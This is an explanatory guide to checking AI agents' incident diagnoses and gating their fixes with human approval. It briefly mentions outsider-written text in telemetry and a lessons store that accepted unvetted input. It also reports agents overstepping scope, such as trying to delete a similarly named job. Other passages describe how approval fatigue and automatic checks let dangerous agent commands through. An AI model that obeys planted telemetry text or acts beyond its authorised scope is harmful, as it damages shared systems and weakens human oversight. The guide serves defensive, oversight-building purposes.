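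The agent may also lack access to relevant data. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a program could not start because its image, the packaged copy of the software, was unavailable. A clean-up policy in the company's AWS account had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to that account, and its report gave no sign that anything was missing. ARGUS is supposed to write "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, and the software alerts it when a search for past incidents or written procedures finds nothing. These safeguards cover only sources that have been connected to the agent.

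Timestamp errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. In the payment incident, the calls slow down before the retries start. If the checkout service's clock runs three minutes slow, the retries appear to start first, and the rush of customers seems like the natural explanation. Mismatched units cause similar trouble. In two of the three systems that Wang and colleagues studied, metrics and logs record time in seconds while traces use milliseconds, so software has to convert them before comparing them.

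Heavily monitored components also tend to look faulty, because an agent can find anomalies only where someone has measured. If the payment service reports 200 metrics and the network reports three, most of the strange readings will come from the payment service, whichever one is at fault. In one system in the *EviRCA* study, a faulty machine's own metrics often showed little or no sign of the fault, which appeared only as slowness in the programs running on it.

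Even with good measurements, the strongest signal often comes from a component affected by the fault rather than the faulty one. Wang and colleagues found that 35% of the system's errors on single-fault incidents occurred because the model chose a downstream component with a more dramatic anomaly. Evidence of the faulty component was missing altogether in only 22.5% of these errors. In the payment incident, an agent could easily blame the checkout service in this way because of its retries and failed orders. The remedy is to trace the calls back from the component with the strongest signal to the earliest abnormal one.

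Runbooks and records of old incidents save time, but they go out of date. Suppose a payment runbook recommends adding servers when memory is high, because a holiday rush caused the problem last year. An agent that retrieves this page may accept its explanation as well as its instructions. Anthropic's agent begins every investigation by reading a file of lessons from earlier incidents. This helps when a problem recurs, but could bias the agent's first guess towards the cause of the last incident. One entry in the file, "query the data first, then theorize," is a partial remedy.

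Such a store also needs controls on what enters it. Somarouthu reports that the Kiro agent's system for recording lessons once accepted any text that was waiting. Budichenko warns in slides for an engineering conference that telemetry can contain text written by outsiders. An agent must therefore treat telemetry as data and never as instructions.

A summary can leave out the one log line that matters. Suppose the payment service's log contains 10,000 timeout messages and one line recording that the cache holds four million objects and has never deleted any. An agent assigned to the logs may accurately tell the coordinating agent that there are widespread timeouts, but the coordinator then won't learn about the cache unless it goes back to the logs. Such omissions are more likely in long investigations because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. A team can reduce the risk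 by having agents report rare messages as well as common ones and attach the query used for each summary.

Adding more agents does not necessarily expose a mistake. If the coordinator tells five agents to examine the period from 14:30, all five will miss the release, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look stronger. Different models can also fail on the same incidents. Two models that Wang and colleagues tested failed on 65 and 71 of 136 incidents from a bank's system. They failed together on 61, compared with the 34 or so expected if their failures had been independent. Both models worked from the same extracted evidence and faced the same ambiguities, though they did not necessarily give the same wrong answer each time.

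The Kiro team puts its hardest questions to models from three providers and sensibly gathers more evidence when they disagree. When the models agree, the engineer still has to check whether they all relied on the same faulty record.

### What an incident brief should contain

An incident brief is the agent's written account of the system's state, the likely cause, the evidence and the proposed next step. The engineer should be able to judge it without repeating the agent's investigation. Google's *AI in SRE* requires agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for an action and their confidence. That record is good for a later review but too long to read while orders are failing.

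ARGUS produces briefs that label the source of each piece of evidence and end with a list of which queries succeeded. When Senja and colleagues showed examples to six engineers at one company, four found the format too dense to use under stress. Several asked for one or two sentences at the top that they could read in ten seconds. One engineer realised during the interview that they usually scrolled past the opening sections to find the summary.

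ARGUS also shows a confidence label, which software calculates from the share of queries that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks, that contributed. Three of the engineers ignored the label under stress or considered it harmful, and one warned that high confidence too early could steer the whole team in the wrong direction. The label measures how successfully the agent gathered evidence, but a hurried reader may take it as the chance that the diagnosis is right. In one test all 20 queries succeeded, which earns "Very High" under the rule, but graders judged the stated cause only partly correct. A brief is safer if it lists what remains unconfirmed.

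A poor brief for the payment incident at 14:52 might read:

> The payment service is overloaded because of a surge in customer traffic. Calls are up 24% and memory is at 95%. The runbook recommends adding servers in this situation. Confidence: high. Recommended action: add four payment servers.

Both numbers are correct, but the explanation is wrong. The brief doesn't show that the agent counted calls instead of orders, or that it considered any other cause, and it omits the release. The recommended action could seem to confirm the diagnosis, since four new servers with empty caches would speed up payments until their memory filled too.

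A better brief takes longer to read, but its first two lines are enough to start with:

> Payment calls are slow and about 48 orders a minute are failing. The 14:00 payment release is the likely cause, and the on-call engineer needs to decide whether to roll it back now. One payment call in five is timing out (query 1). Since 14:00, memory has risen from 40% to 95% on the nine servers with the new version, while it has stayed at 40% on the one server with the old version (query 2). Orders are steady at 100 a second, but calls have risen to 124 a second because checkout is retrying (query 3). The agent infers that the new version keeps objects in memory that it should delete, but nobody has confirmed this in the code. The agent ruled out a rush of customers because orders have not increased, and a network fault because the server with the old version answers at normal speed over the same network.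 The shop keeps only one trace in 100, and the agent could not check whether the release also changed the payment database.

Each query number would be a link, so the engineer can open the memory graph and see the nine rising lines and the flat one. A link is useful only if it leads to the exact query and time range, since a general dashboard will show different data ten minutes later. Because the rejected causes are listed with reasons, a colleague who joins at 15:00 doesn't have to investigate the network again and can object if a reason is weak. The missing database check matters to the decision because the old version may be unable to read data that the new one has changed.

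A person can approve the rollback without accepting the diagnosis, so the explanation about memory stays marked as an inference until someone has read the code.

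## Checking the agent's diagnosis

An on-call engineer who receives a well-written incident brief from an agent still has to decide how much of it to believe. Checking it takes time while the shop is losing orders, so the engineer needs to know roughly how often agents name the wrong cause and which mistakes a quick check is likely to miss.

### How often agents name the right cause

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (Junjielong Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a public test made from 335 failures in three enterprise software systems, with more than 68 GB of metrics, logs and traces. In a sample question, a failure occurred between 09:00 and 09:30 on 25 March 2021, and the model has to name the component that caused it and the reason. The sample answer is "tomcat01" and heavy reading from disk. In January 2025 the best agent answered 11.34% of the questions correctly.

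Agents have improved a great deal since then. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of question to Codex and Claude Code, general-purpose agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell mainly to programmers. Codex got 44.9% right with GPT-5.5 and 46.1% with GLM-5.2. The researchers then added their own software, OpsHarness, which collects lessons from earlier diagnoses of the same system, and the average rose to about 58% with either model. They tested only on the most recent fifth of the cases, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 11.34%. They also left out the most expensive models, such as Claude Opus, because of the cost of running them on many incidents.

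Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests Claude Opus on snapshots of failing systems that run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across many machines. In one task, customers cannot reach a website because a network rule blocks its front end, and the agent has to find that rule among the logs, traces and configuration files. The table also includes RCAEval, a set of deliberately caused faults on which Huang and colleagues ran the same agents.

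| Benchmark | Size | What counts as correct | Best scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 failures, the last fifth used for testing | The right component, plus the reason and start time where the question requires them | 46.1% for a general agent, about 58% with OpsHarness |
| RCAEval | 270 faults in three demonstration services, the last fifth used for testing | As for OpenRCA | 57.4% for a general agent, about 74% with OpsHarness |
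| ITBench-AA | 59 tasks, three attempts at each | Every root cause, with a lower score for each wrong one added | 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 |

ITBench-AA gives an agent zero if it misses any of the true causes. If there is one cause and the agent names it along with a component that isn't at fault, it gets half. A score of 47% therefore mixes incidents the agent solved with others where the engineer still had to work out which of the named components was at fault. More investigation didn't help. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task on average and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigate for too long tend to add symptoms to their list of causes.

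These scores date from May 2026 and the months after, and newer models may well do better. But until a team has its own figures, an engineer should assume that a general agent's diagnosis of an unfamiliar system is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Learning from past incidents seems to make an agent's diagnoses much more accurate. When Huang and colleagues let OpsHarness learn from successive batches of incidents, its accuracy with GPT-5.5 rose from about 40% in the first batch to about 90% in the last, while without the learning it stayed roughly flat. OpsHarness could improve only because it had the true cause of each past incident, which in a working company has to come from people who checked.

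### Why a score may not carry over

An average score hides large differences between systems. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 54.5% of the telecom cases in OpenRCA and 57.1% of the bank cases, but only 23.2% of the online market cases. An older agent designed for OpenRCA solved 31.8% of the market cases with the same model, but scored only 1.9% on RCAEval. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) write that engineers often read the winner of a combined ranking as a recommendation for their own system. They audited that reading across 11 subsystems from three families of benchmarks and concluded that combined rankings hide the winners on individual systems.

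The samples are also small. Every telecom score that Huang and colleagues report is a multiple of one eleventh, so they apparently tested on 11 telecom cases. The rise from 54.5% to 72.7% with OpsHarness would then be two more correct answers.

An agent can also name the right component for the wrong reason. A later version of the benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, adds the path by which each fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of how agents reach their answers, quotes its main result, that agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but followed a verified path in only 61.5%. So at least 19% of the correct answers had no verified path. Programming agents have the same weakness. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding that, depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of the code fixes that passed their tests came from a chaotic or unverified process.

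An engineer should check the agent's explanation even when the agent names the right service. In the payment incident, an agent could correctly blame the payment service but attribute the failure to a rush of customers. That explanation would lead the team to add servers when it needs to remove the release.

Tests built from deliberately caused faults can also be too easy. To build a benchmark such as RCAEval, researchers overload a processor, fill a disk or slow a network, and record what happens. They know the cause for certain, which is rare with real incidents. But *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in the existing datasets, the faulty service also showed the most prominent symptom. An agent that always blamed the component with the most prominent symptom would do well on such a test.

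Researchers can also inject only the faults they have thought of. Real incidents can involve two faults at once, or a cause outside the telemetry, such as the clean-up policy that deleted a program's image in the ARGUS case. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat injected faults as evidence of which method is more accurate, but not of how any method performs when failures arise on their own. Old production incidents give a more realistic mix, although whoever prepares them already knows what went wrong.

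Flaws in the benchmarks may cause some of the errors. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* points to gaps in the evidence OpenRCA supplies, and argues that benchmarks mostly don't measure the hardest parts of the work, including causation and scale. Traversal sells agents for this work, so it has an interest in the argument. If the paper is right about the gaps, no investigator could get a perfect score, and 46% understates what agents can do with complete telemetry.

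### The mistakes agents make

Missing or messy data explains only some of the failures. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that difficulty to study the reasoning on its own. It gave six open-source models a prepared list of alerts and an explicit map of the system. The models could look up a component or trace its connections with simple tools, and had to give a reason for each lookup. Each answer was a ranked list of possible causes, with the path along which each fault would have spread.

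Across 48,000 runs, the researchers identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure, some of which predict whether the final answer is correct. Better telemetry alone will therefore not make diagnoses reliable, at least with models like these. Engineers also have a reason to examine how the agent reached its answer, if they have time.

An agent can mistakenly blame whichever measurement changed most. Huang and colleagues describe a latency spike at about 02:15 in the telecom system. The agent found the right period but blamed a counter of network errors on one machine because it had made the largest jump. That counter is always noisy when the system is busy, so an engineer who knew the system would have discounted it at once. The true cause was an overloaded processor in a container, a packaged program running elsewhere. The processor's reading had risen much less in absolute terms, but from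 a baseline near zero.

Agents may also misjudge when the trouble began. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined an agent's failures on OpenRCA and found that its estimated start times tended to anchor on boundaries. If an agent does the same in a live incident, its brief could give the start of the period it was told to search as the start of the fault.

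*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes an agent mistaking correlation for cause in a kind of outage he has seen many times. The servers that run Claude keep a cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. When the cache is lost, they suddenly have to reprocess many prompts. On his graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors appear, and both fall together.

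Whenever Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, it concluded that request volume had increased and that the team should add servers. He says he has corrected it six or seven times. Adding the correction to Claude's standing instructions deals with this pattern, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations. He says colleagues new to the team "will immediately be swayed". The retries in the payment incident could mislead in the same way. Palcuie doesn't say how often Claude was right about other outages, so his account shows that the mistake recurs but not how common it is.

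Palcuie also describes a case where Claude did better than he would have. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began to return errors. Claude traced them to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, and then to about 200 accounts that had all started sending such requests that evening. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts from the same provider with the same pattern of email address, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and would not have called in the colleagues who deal with account abuse.

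Claude seems to have worked differently in the two cases. In the fraud case, it ran a new query after every finding, and any of the results could have contradicted its diagnosis so far. In the cache outages, as Palcuie tells it, Claude explained the shape of a graph. An engineer can look for this difference in a brief. But an engineer who rejects every diagnosis that differs from the obvious one would have rejected a correct one in the fraud case.

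### Why people accept a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. An engineer makes an error of commission by adding four payment servers because the brief recommends it, and an error of omission by never thinking about the payment database because the brief doesn't mention it. Errors of omission are harder to notice because the engineer has no doubtful claim to check.

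Scepticism alone does not stop an engineer from relying too much on an agent. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behaviour, whatever people feel about the system. An engineer who distrusts the agent but approves its conclusion at 15:00 because orders are failing has relied on it as much as one who trusts it. They explain that language models write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is correct, and that people easily mistake polish for reliability. People who are short of time or attention are more likely to skip the check, and an on-call engineer at night is short of both. Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they once saw the system fail.

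*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about science, facts, long texts and attempts at deception. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, the researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% the model scored alone.

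Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.213). The model got about 46 of the 122 questions right, so the gains amount to about eight more correct answers out of 46 and four out of 76.

The experiment shows that people took good advice much more readily than they recovered from bad advice. It doesn't show that the model's suggestions made people less accurate overall, because accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong. With so few questions, the smaller gain may be real.

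The participants were members of the public, not specialists, and they weren't dealing with a real outage. Engineers know their own systems and can open the raw data, which should help them, but they are also tired and in a hurry. The experiment can't settle which matters more. That would take a controlled trial with on-call engineers.

The same study found that combining people's answers with the model's barely improved accuracy. On the full set of questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination was right 69.3% of the time. The model was wrong and the people right in only 8.9% of cases, less than a third of the model's errors. The model's confidence did not identify those cases, so the researchers could not reliably send people the questions where they were needed. This should worry any team that relies on a sign-off, because an engineer who has only the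 agent's evidence and no more insight than the agent will add very little by approving its diagnosis.

Asking the agent for its second choice takes little effort and may help. On the OpenRCA market cases, Codex with GPT-5.5 ranked the right cause first 23.2% of the time and in its top three 46.4% of the time. On the telecom cases, the longer list added nothing. Xu and colleagues found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct, so a list of alternatives does little good unless the engineer tests one of them.

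*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. Experiments also suggest that explanations can make overreliance worse, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. A link to the right graph is therefore more useful in an incident brief than another paragraph of reasoning.

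Liu and Gao's own experiment tested models as checkers. They asked models to find security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False notes saying that a missing safety check was present lowered the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that raised an alarm never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models checked the code. Instructions to doubt the notes did not reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step improved accuracy by 12 points for one model and by about half that for another, though the smaller gain could be chance.

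A team that wants a second model to review its briefs could reasonably copy the separate step from code review, though incident response is a different task. The team should also direct the reviewer to reassuring claims, such as "the network is healthy" or "no other service is affected", because a false reassurance stops people from looking where the cause may be.

### A way to check a diagnosis

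These findings suggest a short routine. The engineer writes down a guess before reading the brief, reads the raw evidence behind the claims that matter, notes what the diagnosis doesn't explain, and runs one test that would give a different result if the cause were something else.

The engineer can make the guess in half a minute, using only the page and a list of recent changes. At 14:41 in the payment incident, the engineer might write, "Payment release at 14:00? Then only servers with the new version should be slow." The agent is still investigating at that point, so writing the note causes no delay. Palcuie now turns to Claude before he opens his dashboards, and he could still do so and write the note while he waits. If the agent's brief then attributes the problem to a rush of customers, the engineer has a specific disagreement to resolve and is less likely to accept the brief unchecked.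 But the guess is only a second opinion. Palcuie concedes that engineers also blame releases when they see two lines move together on a graph.

The engineer then checks the evidence, but only for claims that would change what happens next. In the poor brief from the payment incident, that claim is the surge in customers, which a single query for the number of orders would disprove. With the better brief, the engineer should start with what the agent ruled out. The agent ruled out a network fault because the one server with the old version answered at normal speed. The engineer can move on if that speed was measured over thousands of requests, but three requests would be weak evidence.

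For people as much as for agents, the best defence against accepting a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the facts is to ask what it leaves unexplained. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud provider who received an alert about slow responses and overloaded front-end containers. Active database sessions had fallen from 391 to 52, and the database was refusing connections within about 40 milliseconds. The engineer concluded that the database was closing connections by mistake. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The drop in sessions was incidental. The processor load on another container had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that container ended the incident.

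The first diagnosis explained the most dramatic number but not why responses were slow or containers overloaded. Connections that fail within 40 milliseconds should, by themselves, make requests fail quickly. An engineer who had written "why are the containers so busy?" under the diagnosis would have had a reason to list processor load by container, which could have revealed the cause before anyone touched the database.

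For the final step, the engineer needs a serious rival explanation and a test that would give a different result under each. Suppose the engineer leans towards the better brief, which attributes the memory growth to the release because it appears on the nine servers running the new version but not on the tenth. A rival explanation is that the tenth server is idle. Perhaps it missed the release because someone had taken it out of normal use, in which case its memory would stay flat whatever version it ran. The engineer can check by counting the payment calls that each server handles. The tenth should be handling about 12 of the 124 calls a second if the brief is right, and almost none if the server is idle.

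Checking again that memory is high or that payments are slow would not help the engineer choose between the two explanations, because either one would produce both symptoms. It also helps to write down the expected number before running the query, because an engineer under pressure who has already seen the result can find a way to make four calls a second fit either explanation.

Sometimes the best test is a change to the live system. Palcuie suggests that if the agent proposes a rollback and rollbacks are easy, the engineer should roll back and see whether the errors fall. This often restores the service fastest, but a drop in errors doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis. A rollback also restarts the payment service and empties its memory, so payments would speed up for a while even if the release hadn't caused the problem. Memory growth after the restart is a better test. Memory use on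 the faulty servers rose from 40% to 95% in 50 minutes, or 1.1 percentage points a minute. At that rate, a server that still had the fault would be up about 11 points ten minutes after the restart, while a healthy one would be nearly flat.

### How much a test adds

The value of a check depends on how many wrong diagnoses pass it. For illustration, suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, which is better than most of the benchmark scores above. Suppose also that 95% of the right diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones pass a test like the count of calls per server, while an engineer who only rereads a fluent summary is convinced by 95% of the right diagnoses and 85% of the wrong ones.

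| Check | Right diagnoses that pass, of 70 | Wrong diagnoses that pass, of 30 | Share of passing diagnoses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Rereading the summary | 66.5 | 25.5 | 72% |
| One test that a rival cause would fail | 66.5 | 6 | 92% |

Both checks approve the same number of right diagnoses, but the test approves fewer wrong ones. Rereading makes the engineer feel more certain, though it barely raises the chance that the diagnosis is right. If the agent is right only 46% of the time, like the best general agent on OpenRCA, a diagnosis that passes the test has an 80% chance of being right, while one approved after rereading has a 49% chance.

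A failed test lowers confidence in the diagnosis from 70% to 13%, because 27.5 of the 100 diagnoses would fail and only 3.5 of those would be right. The engineer should then move to the next cause on the list instead of looking for reasons to keep the first.

About one in twelve diagnoses that pass the test is still wrong. Passing a second test with the same pass rates would raise confidence from 92% to 98%, provided the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. If both use the same mislabelled list of servers, a wrong diagnosis that passes the first will probably pass the second, and confidence should stay close to 92%.

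A team can estimate these rates for itself by running its usual tests on old diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. If six of 30 pass, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 39%. With the other figures unchanged, confidence after a passed test would then be between 85% and 97%, a wide range but still well above 72%.

Whether the test is worth the delay depends on how much time a wrong diagnosis would waste. Suppose the test takes three minutes and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes half an hour, as it did in the database case. At the assumed rates, the test catches 80% of wrong diagnoses, so it saves an average of 24 minutes each time the agent is wrong. It saves time overall if the agent is wrong more than once in eight incidents, ignoring the occasional right diagnosis that fails the test. The test is therefore clearly worth running if the agent is right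 70% of the time, but not if it is right 95% of the time.

If the engineer could try the fix and undo it within two minutes, a wrong guess would waste less time than running the test first. By 15:00 in the payment incident, the shop is losing 750 orders a minute, so the engineer may reasonably roll back based on a likely diagnosis and test the diagnosis afterwards.

### Recording the cause afterwards

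Once the service recovers, the pressure to finish checking the diagnosis disappears, and the team may never do it. Palcuie has Claude draft postmortems, the written reviews after an incident, from chat messages and meeting transcripts. He finds the drafts readable and useful, but says that Claude names a single root cause when several conditions contributed. It also lacks the history behind a system, such as why nobody tested the backup database. His team instructs Claude to insert a to-do item for a person wherever it is uncertain, and a postmortem becomes official only after people have resolved every item. This catches only the uncertainties Claude flags, so he also asks that nobody share a draft before a person has reviewed it.

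Agents use these records in later investigations, so mistakes in them get repeated. After each diagnosis, OpsHarness asks the engineer for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the actual root cause. It tests each proposed lesson on other past cases before adopting it, which should filter out many bad lessons. But the answers for those cases come from the same engineers. If they tend to press thumbs-up as soon as latency falls, the lesson and the test will contain the same error.

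In the payment incident, a restart at 15:05 would lower latency for a while even if the brief was wrong about a rush of customers. An engineer who then approved the brief would teach the agent to expect a rush of customers next time. The feedback form needs another option for incidents where the team has restored the service but not yet found the cause.

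## Deciding which fixes need a person's approval

An engineer who has confirmed the diagnosis still has to judge the fix, because an agent can find the right cause and propose the wrong fix. The six engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed trusted ARGUS's diagnoses but doubted the fixes it recommended. The researchers advise teams to treat proposing commands as a separate function that somebody must explicitly authorise. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before it changes the system. But waiting prolongs the outage, so a team has to decide which fixes justify the delay.

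### Sorting fixes by what a mistake would cost

Four properties of a fix matter most: whether the team can undo it, how much of the system and how many users a mistake could harm (its blast radius), how much harm each minute of waiting does, and how soon the team can tell whether it worked. The table applies them to six common fixes.

| Fix | Can the team undo it? | What could a mistake harm? | How urgent is it? | How soon does the result show? | Sensible starting rule |
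|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | It comes back by itself but loses what was in memory | A small share of capacity, for a minute | High if users notice the fault | A minute or two, though the fault may return | No approval, with a limit on simultaneous restarts |
| Add capacity | Yes, by removing the servers | The budget, and any database the servers share | Moderate, since load often builds gradually | Minutes | No approval below a spending limit |
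| Switch off a feature | Yes, in seconds | Everyone who uses the feature | High if the feature causes errors | Minutes | No approval for switches built for emergencies |
| Roll back a release | Usually, unless the release changed stored data | Every user of the service | High | Minutes for latency, longer for a memory leak | Approval, unless the team has tested this rollback |
| Shift traffic to another region | Yes, but an overload there can outlast the shift | Users in both regions | Very high if a region is down | Minutes | Approval |
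| Delete data | Only from a backup | Anyone who needs the data | Low, unless a disk is nearly full | Free space shows at once, but a missing record may go unnoticed for months | Approval every time, or a person does it |

These ratings describe typical cases. Restarting one of ten payment servers slightly reduces capacity, while restarting the only database stops every payment, so a rule has to specify the target as well as the kind of fix. Broad categories miss such differences. *Agent tool governance*, a guide from GitLab, which sells software for storing and releasing code, sorts an agent's tools into read, write and delete. A restart and a traffic shift would presumably both count as writes, although a mistaken traffic shift can do far more harm.

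The team should also not let the agent rate the risk of its own fixes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists misjudged blast radius as one reason agents do damage. For example, an agent may believe it is changing a test resource when other people share it. In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

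### When a gate pays

Let q be the chance that the proposed fix is wrong, and D the damage if it is. Without a gate, wrong fixes cost an average of q × D per proposal. A reviewer who catches a share r of them prevents r × q × D of that damage. In return, the outage lasts t minutes longer, at a cost of c a minute. Assuming the reviewer never rejects a right fix, a gate is worth having when:

r × q × D > c × t

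In the illustrative cases below, 5% of proposed fixes are wrong, and approval takes eight minutes at $500 a minute.

| Case | Damage if wrong (D) | Wrong fixes caught (r) | The gate saves | The wait costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky change, alert reviewer | $400,000 | 60% | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Restart, alert reviewer | $5,000 | 60% | $150 | $4,000 |
| Risky change, tired reviewer | $400,000 | 15% | $3,000 | $4,000 |

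Requiring approval for the risky change saves more money than it costs if an alert reviewer answers within 24 minutes. If the wait is eight minutes, it still does so as long as the reviewer catches more than 20% of wrong fixes. Requiring approval for restarts would lose money even if every proposed restart were wrong, because the $3,000 it would then save is less than it would cost.

An error rate of 5% assumes an agent with a good record on a familiar kind of incident. At 30%, the gate on the risky change would save $72,000 with an alert reviewer, while the gate on restarts would still save only $900. Reviewers also refuse some correct fixes. If they refuse 5% of them and each refusal adds 20 minutes to the outage, the gate costs another $475 on average, which isn't enough to change any of these results.

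D depends heavily on how quickly the team notices a mistake. Suppose a wrong traffic shift costs $2,500 a minute and takes two minutes to reverse. If the team notices the harm within three minutes, the damage is $12,500 and a gate saves $375. If the team takes an hour to notice, the damage is $155,000 and the gate saves $4,650, slightly more than the wait costs. A team can therefore sometimes replace a gate with better monitoring.

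### Approval fatigue

The reviewer's catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to know, and it can fall without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike automation bias, approval fatigue can occur even when reviewers don't trust the machine.

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If 5% of requests are wrong, and users reject 60% of those and approve everything else, they will approve 97% of all requests.

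Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At any of these rates, requiring approval to prevent the $400,000 mistake would cost more than it saved.

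The 13.6% figure is probably too low for on-call engineers, who review changes to their own service and may see only a few requests in a shift, whereas the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. The fall from 17% to 5% is more useful to an operations team because it suggests that the number of requests matters. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others.

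The automatic check, a model that evaluates each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. But these commands looked obviously dangerous, while a wrong fix in an incident often looks just like a right one. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

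Fatigue is a second reason not to require approval for restarts. If approving restarts all night lowers the share of mistakes an engineer catches from 60% to 15%, requiring approval for the fix that risks a $400,000 mistake saves $9,000 less each time. Some users turn off permission requests when they get too many. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

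A team can measure its catch rate by planting wrong proposals in drills. If engineers catch six of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. Even the low end is above the 20% needed for the approval gate on the $400,000 mistake.

### A rollback that the team can't freely undo

If the 14:00 payment release also changed the format in which the service stores payments, the decision to roll back would be quite different.

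A fixed cost per minute is a poor assumption when an outage is getting worse. If the shop makes $10 on each order, the outage costs about $500 a minute at 14:52, when 48 orders a minute are failing, and $7,500 a minute by 15:00. If timeouts rise steadily, waiting those eight minutes costs about $24,000, six times the figure in the earlier example.

If the format had stayed the same, the engineer would have little reason to wait. The team could reverse a mistaken rollback in a few minutes, and the damage might be $15,000. With a 5% chance that the rollback was a mistake and a 60% chance that review would catch it, requiring approval would save $450 on average, less than one minute's losses at 14:52.

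The new format increases both the chance of error and the damage an error could do. By 14:52 the nine servers running the new version have stored about 280,000 payments that the old version may be unable to read. If the old version is restored, refunds on those payments could fail, or it could treat the payments as unpaid and charge customers again. Releasing the new version again would not reverse those charges.

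The rollback can therefore be wrong even if the diagnosis is right. If nobody has checked whether the old version can read the new records, the team might estimate a 50% chance that it can't. If the damage would be $400,000, a reviewer who catches 60% of such mistakes saves an average of $120,000, or five times the cost of the eight-minute wait.

But the reviewer can catch this mistake only if the request mentions the new format. An engineer who sees only a graph of memory on nine servers has no reason to refuse. As a quick test, the engineer can have the tenth server, which still runs the old version, look up a payment that one of the other nine stored. If the lookup fails, the team should not roll back yet. If it succeeds, the engineer should still test a refund, which may use parts of the record that a lookup does not.

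The team can also make the decision less urgent by restarting the nine servers one at a time, which takes about ten minutes and needs no approval under the rule in the table. Restarting returns their memory use to around 40%, and after the release, memory took 40 minutes to grow from that level to one that triggered a page. While the restarted service is healthy, waiting does almost no harm. The payment team can use the time to test the old version or to release a corrected new one, which would make the rollback unnecessary. Before the restarts, the agent should save a copy of one server's memory. If retries keep the service overloaded, the team also has to hold back traffic.

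### What an approval request must show

Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* argues that an approval should link the evidence, the exact action, the person who decides, the deadline and what the system did afterwards. In its example, an agent proposes to clear an outdated cache of prices on one checkout server. The request lists the server, the action, the expected effect and how much of the system the action could affect. A proposal that left the reviewer to type in the server's name would not be specific enough to approve. Papapanagiotou would also require a dry run, which previews a change without making it. For the payment rollback, the dry run would list the nine servers and the version each would receive.

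A request that the agent sends at 14:53 might read:

> Should the agent roll back the payment service on nine servers to the version from before 14:00? The release changed how the service stores payments, and nobody has confirmed that the old version can read the 280,000 payments stored since then. If it can't, refunds may fail and customers may pay twice, and releasing the new version again will not undo these problems. Memory has risen from 40% to 95% on these nine servers but not on the one running the old version (query 2). The rollback takes about four minutes and should bring 99% of payment calls back under 500 milliseconds. If you decline or do not answer, the agent will restart the nine servers one at a time instead. The payment team's on-call engineer has until 14:56 to decide. The request then passes to the backup engineer and expires at 15:03.

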